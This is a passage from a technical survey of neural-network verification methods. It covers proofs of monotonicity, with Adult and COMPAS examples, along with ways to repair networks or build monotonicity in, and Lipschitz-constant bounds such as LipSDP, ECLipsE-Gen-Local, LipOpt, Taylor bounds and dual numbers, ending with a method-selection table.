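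| Feature | Proved increasing, RecurJac | Proved increasing, bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Weekly hours | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a decrease in any case. Over all five features, bound propagation proved monotonicity in 208 of the 500 cases, 22 more than RecurJac. Shi and colleagues expect the gap to widen on larger networks, which would fit their results for Lipschitz constants.

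They also conclude that the network learned "little monotonicity" on capital gain and capital loss. This doesn't follow, because the test was inconclusive for most people. The bounds for capital gain are also likely to be loose. A few people report very large sums, so the full range probably extends far beyond typical values, and a wide range makes more neurons unstable.

Sivaraman and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. They trained a smaller network on Adult, with three layers and 16 neurons per hidden layer, and examined capital gain and weekly hours. For each person, they searched for another value of the feature at which the output contradicted monotonicity. They found one for about 1 per cent of test cases with one feature and 20 per cent with the other, although their tables disagree about which feature had more. For both features, at least four in five people had no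 contradiction. This search is weaker than a proof because it compares other values only with the person's actual one, and the network was different. Still, the results suggest that a share of 5 per cent may be due more to the bounds than to what such networks learn.

### The missing exact answer

Shi and colleagues could have counted the cases their test missed. Only one feature varies, so the network has a single input, and a program can follow that input from one end of its range to the other. It computes the slope of the current linear piece, finds the next point where some neuron's pre-activation reaches zero, and continues from there.

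In the example network, as x1 rises from −1 to 1 along the line x2 = 0.2, neurons a and d become active at x1 = −0.2, b at 0.2 and c at 0.5. The output's slopes on the four resulting pieces are 0, −1, 0 and 2. The output first falls and later rises, so it is not monotonic in x1 on this line.

The Adult network could in principle have on the order of 512³ pieces on a line, or about 134 million, but a trained network normally has far fewer. The check is even simpler for features like education level, which is a whole number from 1 to 16 in this dataset, so 16 evaluations of the network cover every possible value.

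The experiment therefore shows that linear relaxation proves more than RecurJac, but its task does not require bounds. Bounds become useful when several features vary at once and listing the pieces and trying every value are both impractical.

### A rising score and a falling probability

The table describes the "predicted confidence" in a high income, but Shi and colleagues bounded the Jacobian of "the output class for high income level". They don't say whether the network has one output or two. If it has one, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability, the output and the probability rise together. If it has a score for each class, the usual softmax probability depends on the difference between the scores, so increasing a feature lowers the probability of a high income if it raises the high-income score by 1 and the low-income score by 2.

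A class's score can rise with an input while its probability stays the same. Suppose neurons c and d of the example network are the class scores. On the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.8), both rise with each input, but c is always exactly 1 below d. Score c therefore passes the strict test, although the probability of its class stays at 27 per cent. Testing the difference between the scores instead avoids this problem. It is unclear which output Shi and colleagues used, so their percentages may not apply to the probability.

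### From one person's line to every input

Each proof in the Adult experiment covers one line through one person's data. It doesn't cover someone with a different job or education, or changes to two features at once.

The function 2 − 2x − 2y + 3xy, with x and y between 0 and 1, shows what such a check can miss. It equals x on the line y = 1 and y on the line x = 1, so it increases along both lines through (1, 1). But it is 1 at (1, 1) and 2 at (0, 0), so lowering both inputs raises the output. This happens because the function decreases on other lines, such as y = 0, where it equals 2 − 2x. If a function is increasing in each feature on every line in the box parallel to that feature's axis, lowering both inputs cannot raise the output.

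*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend. Four of its 13 features, such as the number of earlier convictions, should only raise the risk score. For one person, a trained network's output rose with each of these features separately. But the network gave a higher risk to a hypothetical person who had the same or lower values for all four and was otherwise identical.

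To exclude such cases, Liu and colleagues compute the smallest partial derivative over the whole input domain. For a network with one hidden layer, output weights a_i and first-layer weights w_ij, the derivative with respect to x_j is

Σ a_i·w_ij·z_i,

where z_i is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is not. Liu and colleagues minimise this sum with a mixed-integer programme like LipMIP's, which ties every z_i to the same input x. If the minimum is at least zero for every feature that should be monotonic, the network is weakly monotonic everywhere in the domain. The solver can stop as soon as its lower bound reaches zero. With 100 hidden neurons, it took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine.

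Keeping x in the problem is essential on such a large region. If every neuron is unstable and the slopes are free, the optimization can set the slopes along one path from the input to the output to 1 and all the others to 0, which leaves only the product of the weights on that path. A single path with a negative product therefore makes the lower bound negative, and the sign test proves no more than the signs of the weights already show. In four networks that Liu and colleagues examined, 28 to 43 per cent of the paths from monotonic features had negative products. A Jacobian bound with free slopes would probably fail on these networks unless a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, first split the domain into many smaller boxes.

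Network depth limits mixed-integer programmes, so Liu and colleagues divide a deep network into two-layer blocks and verify each block separately. If every block is monotonically increasing, so is the network. The converse is false, since two decreasing blocks in a row form an increasing function. To make the check likely to succeed, they train every block to be increasing.

### Why no check is fast on every network

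Wurm proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic in one input is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but proving that none exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true.

The proof turns a formula into a network g whose output is between 0 and 1. If the formula can be true, g is positive for some input z, and otherwise it is zero everywhere. The proof then adds an input t, between 0 and 1, and a neuron that outputs σ(g(z) − t). This output is zero for every t if g(z) is zero, but falls from g(z) to zero as t rises if g(z) is positive. The output is therefore non-decreasing in t exactly when the formula can never be true. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established this hardness for ReLU networks, in a study of rules extracted from networks to explain them.

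By Wurm's classification, monotonicity is exactly as hard as the output properties that verifiers already check. A verifier can run two copies of the network, on x and on the same input with x_j raised by t, and ask whether the second output is ever lower. This needs no Jacobian, but it suits linear relaxation badly. For a single ReLU with x between −1 and 1 and t between 0 and 1, the best pair of lines gives

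σ(x + t) − σ(x) ≥ (t − 1)/2.

At t = 0 the bound is −½, although the true difference is zero. As t shrinks, the difference shrinks too, but the error of the lines stays the same. A Jacobian bound avoids this problem because it bounds the rate of change instead of the difference. For a ReLU, the slope is always in [0, 1], which proves that the function never decreases.

*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of wildfire detection, also checks monotonicity through output properties, but only along one line in input space at a time. For each pair of a background and a target, it adds a linear layer in front of the network so that a single number s controls the whole input. The verifier then checks a condition on the output for all s between 1 and some maximum. The result covers only that pair, much like a single case in the Adult experiment. A condition on one output has to compare it with a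 fixed value, such as the output at s = 1, so it can show that the output never falls below its starting value, but it does not exclude a rise followed by a partial fall.

For networks with smooth activations, *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) uses upper bounds on second derivatives. If the slope at a point is m and can change by at most H per unit of distance, it stays positive within a distance of m/H. This reasoning doesn't work for ReLU networks, because their slope jumps at every kink.

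### Repairing a network or building in the property

A network can be proved monotonic only if it is monotonic, and ordinary training often produces networks that aren't. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore correct the output at prediction time. If the output should increase with a feature, their upper envelope replaces the output at x with the highest output at any input with the same or a lower value of that feature. The corrected output is monotonic even if the original network isn't.

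On the line x2 = 0.2 of the example network, the output falls from 0 to −0.4, stays there and then rises to 0.6. Its upper envelope is 0 until the output returns to 0 at x1 = 0.7, and then follows the output. A lower envelope, which uses the lowest output at the same or higher values of x1, is −0.4 until x1 = 0.5.

The search for an envelope value starts from a known input, so it is much easier than a search for an arbitrary counterexample pair. On a car fuel-consumption dataset, the envelope search added a few seconds to a prediction, whereas finding the worst pair took 48 minutes for a network with only 12 neurons per hidden layer. On the Adult dataset, accuracy remained at 84 per cent. Sivaraman and colleagues also add counterexamples to the training data. This removed 62 per cent of the violations on average, but it does not guarantee monotonicity without the envelope.

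Liu and colleagues instead repeat training until the network passes their check. They penalise negative derivatives at 1,024 random inputs in each training step and multiply the penalty by ten whenever verification fails. The final network needs no correction when it is in use.

Another option is to design the network so that it cannot violate monotonicity. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) gives the simplest sufficient condition, that no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases. The product along every path is then non-negative, so the sign test succeeds on any region. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) meets this condition by computing with the absolute value of each weight, so the stored weights can take either sign during training.

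Liu and colleagues point out that a ReLU network with non-negative weights is always convex, so it can't represent an output that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Other designs combine maxima and minima to avoid this limit. The networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) take the maximum of several increasing linear functions, pass each maximum through a small monotonic network, and output the lowest result. The paper proves that this design can approximate monotonic functions in general.

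Such a guarantee doesn't ensure good results after training. Liu and colleagues compared their certified networks with three designs that are monotonic by construction, including an older min-max network and deep lattice networks, built from interpolated look-up tables. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Data | Non-negative weights | Min-max | Deep lattice | Trained until certified |
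|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.3% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| Loan defaults | 65.1% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 64.7% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 66.3% |

The certified networks rank first in every comparison, but their lead is only 0.1 percentage points on loans, and on X-rays it is about as large as the variation between runs. The comparison includes no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much requiring monotonicity itself reduces accuracy.

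A bound on the Lipschitz constant can also guarantee monotonicity. If a network g has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most L, every partial derivative is at least −L, so g(x) + L·x_j never decreases in x_j. The software library *Monotonic Networks* implements Lipschitz monotonic networks and limits the norms of their weight matrices during training. These limits also bound the product of the norms, so this approach can use the Lipschitz bound that takes the least computation and needs no bound propagation.

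## When is a different kind of method the better choice?

Almost all the bounds so far use the ℓ∞ norm to measure changes to the input and output. Control engineers often use the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, instead, as do many theorems about how well a network generalises. For ℓ2, a different family of methods uses one matrix condition to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, without bounding individual Jacobian entries. There are also separate methods for smooth activations and for perturbations with only one degree of freedom.

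### What the norm changes

When RecurJac bounds the ℓ2 norm of a Jacobian, it keeps only the largest absolute value of each entry, which discards the signs. This can loosen the bound for a network with several outputs, because the ℓ2 norm, which is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, then depends on the signs. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every vector by √2, but the 2 × 2 matrix of ones can stretch a vector by 2. For an n × n matrix with perpendicular rows of 1s and −1s, dropping the signs raises the norm from √n to n, so RecurJac's bound can be too large by a factor of √n. The ℓ∞ norm doesn't depend on the signs, because it is computed from the sums of absolute values along each row.

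With a single output, the ℓ2 norm is the length of the gradient, and bounding each entry separately loses less. For the example network on the full square, bound propagation gives the entry ranges [−1, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1], which limit the length to √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. The true maximum is 2√2, about 2.83. Bounding the squares of the entries with chords would tighten the limit here too. The square of an entry J in [L, U] is at most (L + U)J − LU, and the two chords add up to 3q + 5, where q is neuron b's product as before. Since q is at most 2, the length is at most √11, about 3.32.

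A user can also convert a constant from one norm to the other. If no input changes by more than m, the Euclidean length of the change is at most √d·m for d inputs. For one output, an ℓ2 constant L₂ therefore gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L₂·‖x − y‖₂ ≤ √d·L₂·‖x − y‖∞,

so √d·L₂ is a sound bound on the ℓ∞ constant. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, state the general rule for any two such norms. The factor is 28 for an MNIST image, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 111 for TinyImageNet. The conversion loses nothing if all the gradient's entries have the same absolute value, as in (2, −2), where √2·2√2 = 4. If only one entry is non-zero, the result is too large by the full factor. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ constant for one output is already a sound ℓ2 bound, but it can be loose by the same factor.

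The region also needs converting, because the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are at a Euclidean distance of √d·ε from its centre. A local ℓ2 bound must therefore hold on a ball of that larger radius. Even changing every pixel of an MNIST image by one level moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.11.

The LipSDP results in Shi and colleagues' tables are only a reference point, because LipSDP computes a global ℓ2 constant, which then has to be converted. Their small fully connected networks have 16 inputs, so the conversion factor is 4, and the converted value of 27.27 corresponds to an ℓ2 constant of about 6.8. The tables don't show how much of the 27.27 comes from LipSDP itself, from the conversion, or from covering the whole input space.

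### LipSDP: one inequality per neuron

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. It compares two inputs and follows the difference between them through the network. Let Δv be the difference between a ReLU neuron's two pre-activations and Δz the difference between its two outputs. Since Δz equals Δv times some number from 0 to 1,

Δz·(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron i a weight λ_i ≥ 0 and looks for the largest F such that

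‖Δx‖² − F·‖Δf‖² ≥ Σ λ_i·Δz_i·(Δv_i − Δz_i)

for every choice of Δx and the Δz_i. In the real network, the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δf‖ is at most ‖Δx‖/√F, and 1/√F is a sound bound on the Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition says that a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Maximising F under such a condition is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem for which general solvers exist.

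The calculation for the example network can be done by hand. Let u = Δx1 + Δx2 and w = Δx1 − Δx2, so that ‖Δx‖² = (u² + w²)/2. With λ = 1 for neuron a, the terms containing u are u²/2 − Δa(u − Δa), which is at least Δa²/2. The same argument applies to neuron b and w, so the total is at least (Δa² + Δb²)/2. With λ = ½ for c and d, repeating the step in the next layer gives a lower bound of (Δc² + Δd²)/4. Since (Δc − Δd)² is at most 2(Δc² + Δd²), the condition holds for F = 1/8. The bound is √8, about 2.83, which is the exact ℓ2 constant.

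Multiplying by √2 gives 4, the exact ℓ∞ constant, while bound propagation without branching gave 4.57. This network is unusually favourable, because its first two weight matrices stretch all directions equally and even the product of the layers' ℓ2 norms is exact.

The biases cancel when one input is subtracted from the other, so the programme contains no information about where a neuron switches. Its bound is therefore the same for every region, and is 2.83 even on the ball around (−0.5, 0), where the output is constant. LipSDP also allows each neuron's slope to vary independently, so its bound is at least 2 for 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x).

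LipSDP-Neuron, the variant used in this calculation, has one weight per neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but looser. On a random ReLU network with 25 layers of 60 neurons, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports a bound of 7.9 after 417 seconds for LipSDP-Neuron and 30.6 after 186 seconds for LipSDP-Layer. The product of the layers' norms was about 107,000. From 5 to 25 layers, LipSDP-Neuron's time grew from 3.8 to 417 seconds, roughly as the cube of the depth, which is slower than the exponential growth the paper attributes to LipSDP.

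### Why neurons can't simply be paired

LipSDP originally had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which added inequalities for pairs of neurons to tighten the bound. For two neurons in the same layer, it assumed

(Δz1 − Δz2)·((Δv1 − Δv2) − (Δz1 − Δz2)) ≥ 0.

This is false in general. For example, the one-input network f(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both pre-activations change by the same amount, so Δv1 − Δv2 = 0 and the inequality becomes −(Δz1 − Δz2)² ≥ 0. This forces Δz1 = Δz2, so the programme would certify a Lipschitz constant of 0.

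LipSDP-Network is unsuitable for certificates because it assumes that the slope condition holds between two neurons' changes from one input to another. The condition does hold between two neurons' values at one input, since both apply the same ReLU. But a Lipschitz bound depends on how each neuron changes between two inputs, and the condition can fail for those changes because one neuron can be active while the other is not. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't apply the condition to pairs of neurons, so they remain sound.

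### Solving the programme one layer at a time

In the hand calculation, we chose the weights for the first layer, kept the leftover quadratic expression, and then moved to the second layer. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* turns this procedure into an algorithm. The matrix in LipSDP's condition links only neighbouring layers, so the large condition is equivalent to a chain of small ones. The algorithm passes the leftover expression along this chain as a "messenger matrix". In the example, this matrix is half the identity after the first layer and a quarter of the identity after the second.

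At each layer, the algorithm looks only at the messenger matrix and the weight matrices of that layer and the next. It chooses the λ_i that leave as much as possible for the next layer to use. The number of small problems grows in proportion to the depth, but the choices may not be the best for the network as a whole. There are three variants:

- Acc gives every neuron its own weight and solves a small semidefinite programme for each layer.
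- Fast uses one weight per layer.
- CF also uses one weight per layer and computes it from a formula, so it needs no solver. It first widens every slope range to include zero.

The messenger matrix also makes the bound local. At each layer, it gives a Lipschitz constant for every neuron's pre-activation as a function of the network's input. Within the ball, the pre-activation can differ from its value at the centre by at most this constant times the radius. This limits the range of slopes the neuron can have, and the algorithm uses the narrower range when it chooses the weights for that layer.

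In the example network, neurons a and b are both active throughout the Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0). Their pre-activations are both 0.2 at the centre and have Lipschitz constants of √2, so they stay between 0.06 and 0.34. The algorithm therefore merges the first two weight matrices into one, which makes the pre-activations of c and d equal to 2x1 − 1 and 2x2, each with a constant of 2. Neuron c is inactive because its pre-activation stays between −0.8 and −0.4. Only d is unstable, and the final bound is 2, which is exact, compared with LipSDP's global bound of 2.83.

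The tests used random fully connected networks with five inputs and two outputs, on a ball of radius 1. Twenty ReLU networks had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, and twenty networks with a smoother activation, ELU, had 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons. The table shows the largest network of each group, with times measured on a laptop.

| Method | 25 layers of 60: bound | Time | 70 layers of 120: bound | Time |
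|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 7.9 | 417 s | 32,328 | 1,604 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 30.6 | 186 s | 678,056 | 412 s |
| Acc | 0.002 | 36 s | 4,764 | 1,431 s |
| Fast | 26.9 | 34 s | 52,767 | 352 s |
| CF | 206 | 0.3 s | 28.4 million | 3.4 s |

On the deeper network, LipSDP ran on blocks of ten layers, with three processes in parallel, and multiplied the blocks' constants. This keeps the running time manageable, but the resulting bound doesn't account for any cancellation between blocks.

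Acc's lead in the table is not typical. On 11 of the 20 smaller networks, its local bound was higher than LipSDP-Neuron's global one, although the true local constant can't exceed the global constant. On those networks, choosing the weights layer by layer loosened the bound more than the local information tightened it. When it is feasible to run both methods, the lower of the two bounds is the better one to use.

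When local information helps, it can make the bound far tighter. On 12 of the 20 larger networks, Acc's bound was below 0.01, while LipSDP-Neuron's ranged from 0.2 to 1,760. The results are probably this extreme because the effect compounds across layers. Tight bounds in the early layers give narrow slope ranges, which keep the next layers' bounds tight, while loose early bounds make later ones loose. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports no gradient norms or exact values for these 20 networks, so there is no independent check on how close the very low bounds are to the true local Lipschitz constants.

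A test with a shrinking ball does include such a check. The network had 30 layers of 128 neurons with leaky ReLU. The norm of its gradient at the centre was 0.0015, so the true constant is at least 0.0015.

| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 million | 2.2 million | 20.6 million |
| 1/5 | 84,710 | 660,300 | 12.0 million |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 67,540 | 6.0 million |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2.7 million |
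| 1/3,125 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.6 million |

Between radius 1/5 and 1/25, Acc's bound falls by a factor of about nine million. CF's bound never drops this way, probably because CF widens the slope ranges. It resets the range of a neuron whose slope is known to be exactly 1 to [0, 1], unless every neuron in that layer has a fixed slope. The bounds don't always fall as the ball shrinks. At radius 1/625, between the last two rows, Acc's bound rose slightly to 0.0022, so the larger ball gave the better bound.

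For images, the useful radii are small. On an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, Fast's bound was 78.7 at radius 1/2 and 78.6 at radius 1/8. At radius 1/256, it fell to between about 15 and 21 for most images. Changing every pixel by one gray level gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.11, just under 1/8, so local information barely helps at that scale. It is more useful for perturbations that are small in total, such as a change to a few pixels.

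A second MNIST network, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian, had a product of layer norms of 236. Its average certified radius was 6.14 times as large with the local bounds as with this product. The certificate divides the margin by √2·L₂ because the difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the score vector in the ℓ2 norm. The corresponding factor for ℓ∞ is 2.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* cites RecurJac and the bound-propagation method but doesn't test either. It compares mostly with other semidefinite methods and with fast global estimates, all in the ℓ2 norm. Its experiments therefore don't show whether it would beat bound propagation on the same ball, even after converting between norms. A comparison in the ℓ∞ norm would have been informative, because with five inputs the conversion factor would have been only 2.2. The published algorithm handles only fully connected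 networks, and extending it to convolutions is future work.

### Smooth activations: polynomials

LipOpt, which Latorre and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats the Jacobian norm as a polynomial. For a single output, the ℓ∞ norm of the Jacobian is the largest value of t1·J1 + … + td·Jd when every t_j lies between −1 and 1. Each entry J_j is a sum over paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. In the example network, the polynomial is

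t1·(p + q) + t2·(p − q), where p = (s_c − s_d)·s_a and q = (s_c + s_d)·s_b.

The polynomial's maximum over all slopes between 0 and 1 is 4. Bound propagation replaces each product with straight lines, while LipOpt keeps the products and relaxes the polynomial problem as a whole. Each extra layer adds a slope to every path, which raises the polynomial's degree. Neurons in the same layer never appear on the same path, and LipOpt relies on this sparsity to keep the relaxation tractable. It still lets the slopes vary independently, so even an exact solution to the polynomial problem would retain the error this causes.

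### Smooth activations: curvature

If the activations are smooth, a bound on the second derivatives limits how far the gradient can move from its value at the centre. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. If its ℓ2 norm is at most H on a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x0, the local ℓ2 constant is at most

‖∇f(x0)‖₂ + H·ε.

If a function's second derivative is at most H in absolute value, its Lipschitz constant within ε of x0 is at most the absolute slope at x0 plus εH. For tanh at x0 = 1, the slope is 0.42 and H is 0.77, so with ε = 0.2 the bound is 0.574, compared with a true constant of 0.559. This method doesn't apply to ReLU, which has no finite H because its slope jumps at the kink.

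The same information bounds the output directly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, arrange such bounds by how many derivatives they use at the centre:

- With the value only: f(x0) + L₂ε.
- With the gradient: f(x0) + ‖∇f(x0)‖₂·ε + ½Hε².
- With the Hessian: f(x0) + ‖∇f(x0)‖₂·ε + ½κε² + Tε³/6.

Here κ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x0, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative, and T bounds how fast the Hessian changes. For the same tanh example, with global values of L₂, H and T, the three upper bounds are 0.962, 0.861 and 0.848, and the true maximum is 0.834. Most of the error in the last bound comes from replacing the negative curvature at x0 with zero. Keeping the negative curvature would give 0.835, but in many dimensions doing so requires solving a non-convex problem. Entesari and Fazlyab found the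 gain too small to justify the computation.

Bounds that use more derivatives are better only on small regions. The gradient bound is better than the value bound when ε is at most 2(L₂ − ‖∇f(x0)‖₂)/H, which is 1.5 in the example. The Hessian bound is better than the gradient bound when ε is at most 3(H − κ)/T, which is 1.15 in the example. All three take little compute once the constants are known, so a program can compute them all and use the smallest.

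Depth makes the constants much larger. When one function feeds into another, the second derivative of the result is the outer function's curvature times the square of the inner slope, plus the outer slope times the inner curvature. Suppose a chain of single neurons applies tanh(2x) repeatedly. The bound on the slope is 2, 4 and 8 after one, two and three layers, while the bound on the curvature is 3.1, 18.5 and 86. After three layers, the gradient bound can beat the value bound only when ε is below about 0.19.

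Sharifi and Fazlyab reduce this growth by splitting each activation into a linear part and a remainder. A slope in [0, 1] becomes ½ plus a remainder between −½ and ½. For two weight matrices with one activation layer between them, this gives the bound

½·‖W_2‖·‖W_1‖ + ½·‖W_2W_1‖,

which is never larger than the product ‖W_2‖·‖W_1‖. For the last two layers of the example network in the ℓ∞ norm, the product is 4 and the new bound is 3. The true maximum over free slopes is 2. With local slope ranges, the linear part can take a different slope for each neuron. If both neurons are known to be active, the remainder vanishes and the bound is exactly 2. The method needs only matrix products and norms, so it runs efficiently on a GPU, and it applies to ReLU networks as well. Sharifi and Fazlyab then use these local Lipschitz bounds to bound the Hessian of smooth networks.

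A Taylor expansion also reduces the loss from converting norms. On an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε with d inputs, the value bound becomes f(x0) + √d·L₂·ε, so it pays the full conversion factor. The gradient bound becomes

f(x0) + ‖∇f(x0)‖₁·ε + ½·H·d·ε².

The gradient term uses the correct norm for the ball, so converting between norms loosens only the remainder. For an MNIST image and ε = 0.01, the remainder is about 0.04·H.

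These methods keep the network's actual gradient at the centre of the input region, while the slopes of CROWN's linear bounds need not match the gradient at any point. For larger regions, the methods in both papers split the input region into smaller pieces.

### Perturbations with one degree of freedom

Some perturbations, such as brightening an image or adding haze, change all the inputs together according to a single number t. A Lipschitz constant over a ball also covers every other change within the ball, so it can greatly overestimate how much these perturbations affect the network's output.

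Laurel and colleagues (2022) use dual numbers to bound the Clarke Jacobian for perturbations of this kind. A dual number consists of a value and its derivative with respect to t. To cover a range of t, a program replaces both parts with intervals and passes them forward through the network. A linear layer transforms the value and the derivative with the same weights. At a ReLU, the program multiplies the derivative by the neuron's slope, or by the interval [0, 1] if the neuron is unstable.

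In the example network, let both inputs rise together, from (0.85, 0.15) to (0.95, 0.25). All four neurons are active on this path.

| Quantity | Value range | Derivative in t |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 to 1.2 | 2 |
| b | 0.7 | 0 |
| c | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2 |
| d | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 |
| f = c − d | 0.4 | 0 |

The output doesn't change, although the local Lipschitz constant on the smallest ball containing the path is 4. (The value range for f uses the zero derivative. Subtracting the ranges of c and d directly would give 0.2 to 0.6.) One forward pass covers all outputs, and the compute it needs does not grow with the number of Jacobian columns. Its weakness, as with interval arithmetic, is that it doesn't track how different neurons' derivatives depend on the same t.

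### Choosing a method

The sizes below come from the published tests and are not hard limits. *ExLipBaB* can stop early, once its upper bound is within a chosen factor of its lower bound.

| Norm | Activation | Network or region | Result needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ReLU or smooth | Up to about 94,000 hidden neurons, few layers | Sound local bound | Linear bound propagation |
| ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | ReLU | Usually under 100 hidden neurons | Exact value | LipMIP |
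| Any ℓp | Piecewise linear | Up to about 50 hidden neurons | Exact value | *ExLipBaB* |
| ℓ2 | Bounded slope | Up to about 1,500 neurons | Sound global bound | LipSDP-Neuron |
| ℓ2 | Bounded slope | Deep, fully connected, about 8,000 neurons | Sound local bound | *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* |
| ℓ2, or ℓ∞ after conversion | Smooth | Small region, few layers | Sound output or local bound | Hessian or Taylor bounds |
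| Change in one scalar | ReLU or smooth | One-parameter path | Sound bound on the derivative | Dual numbers |
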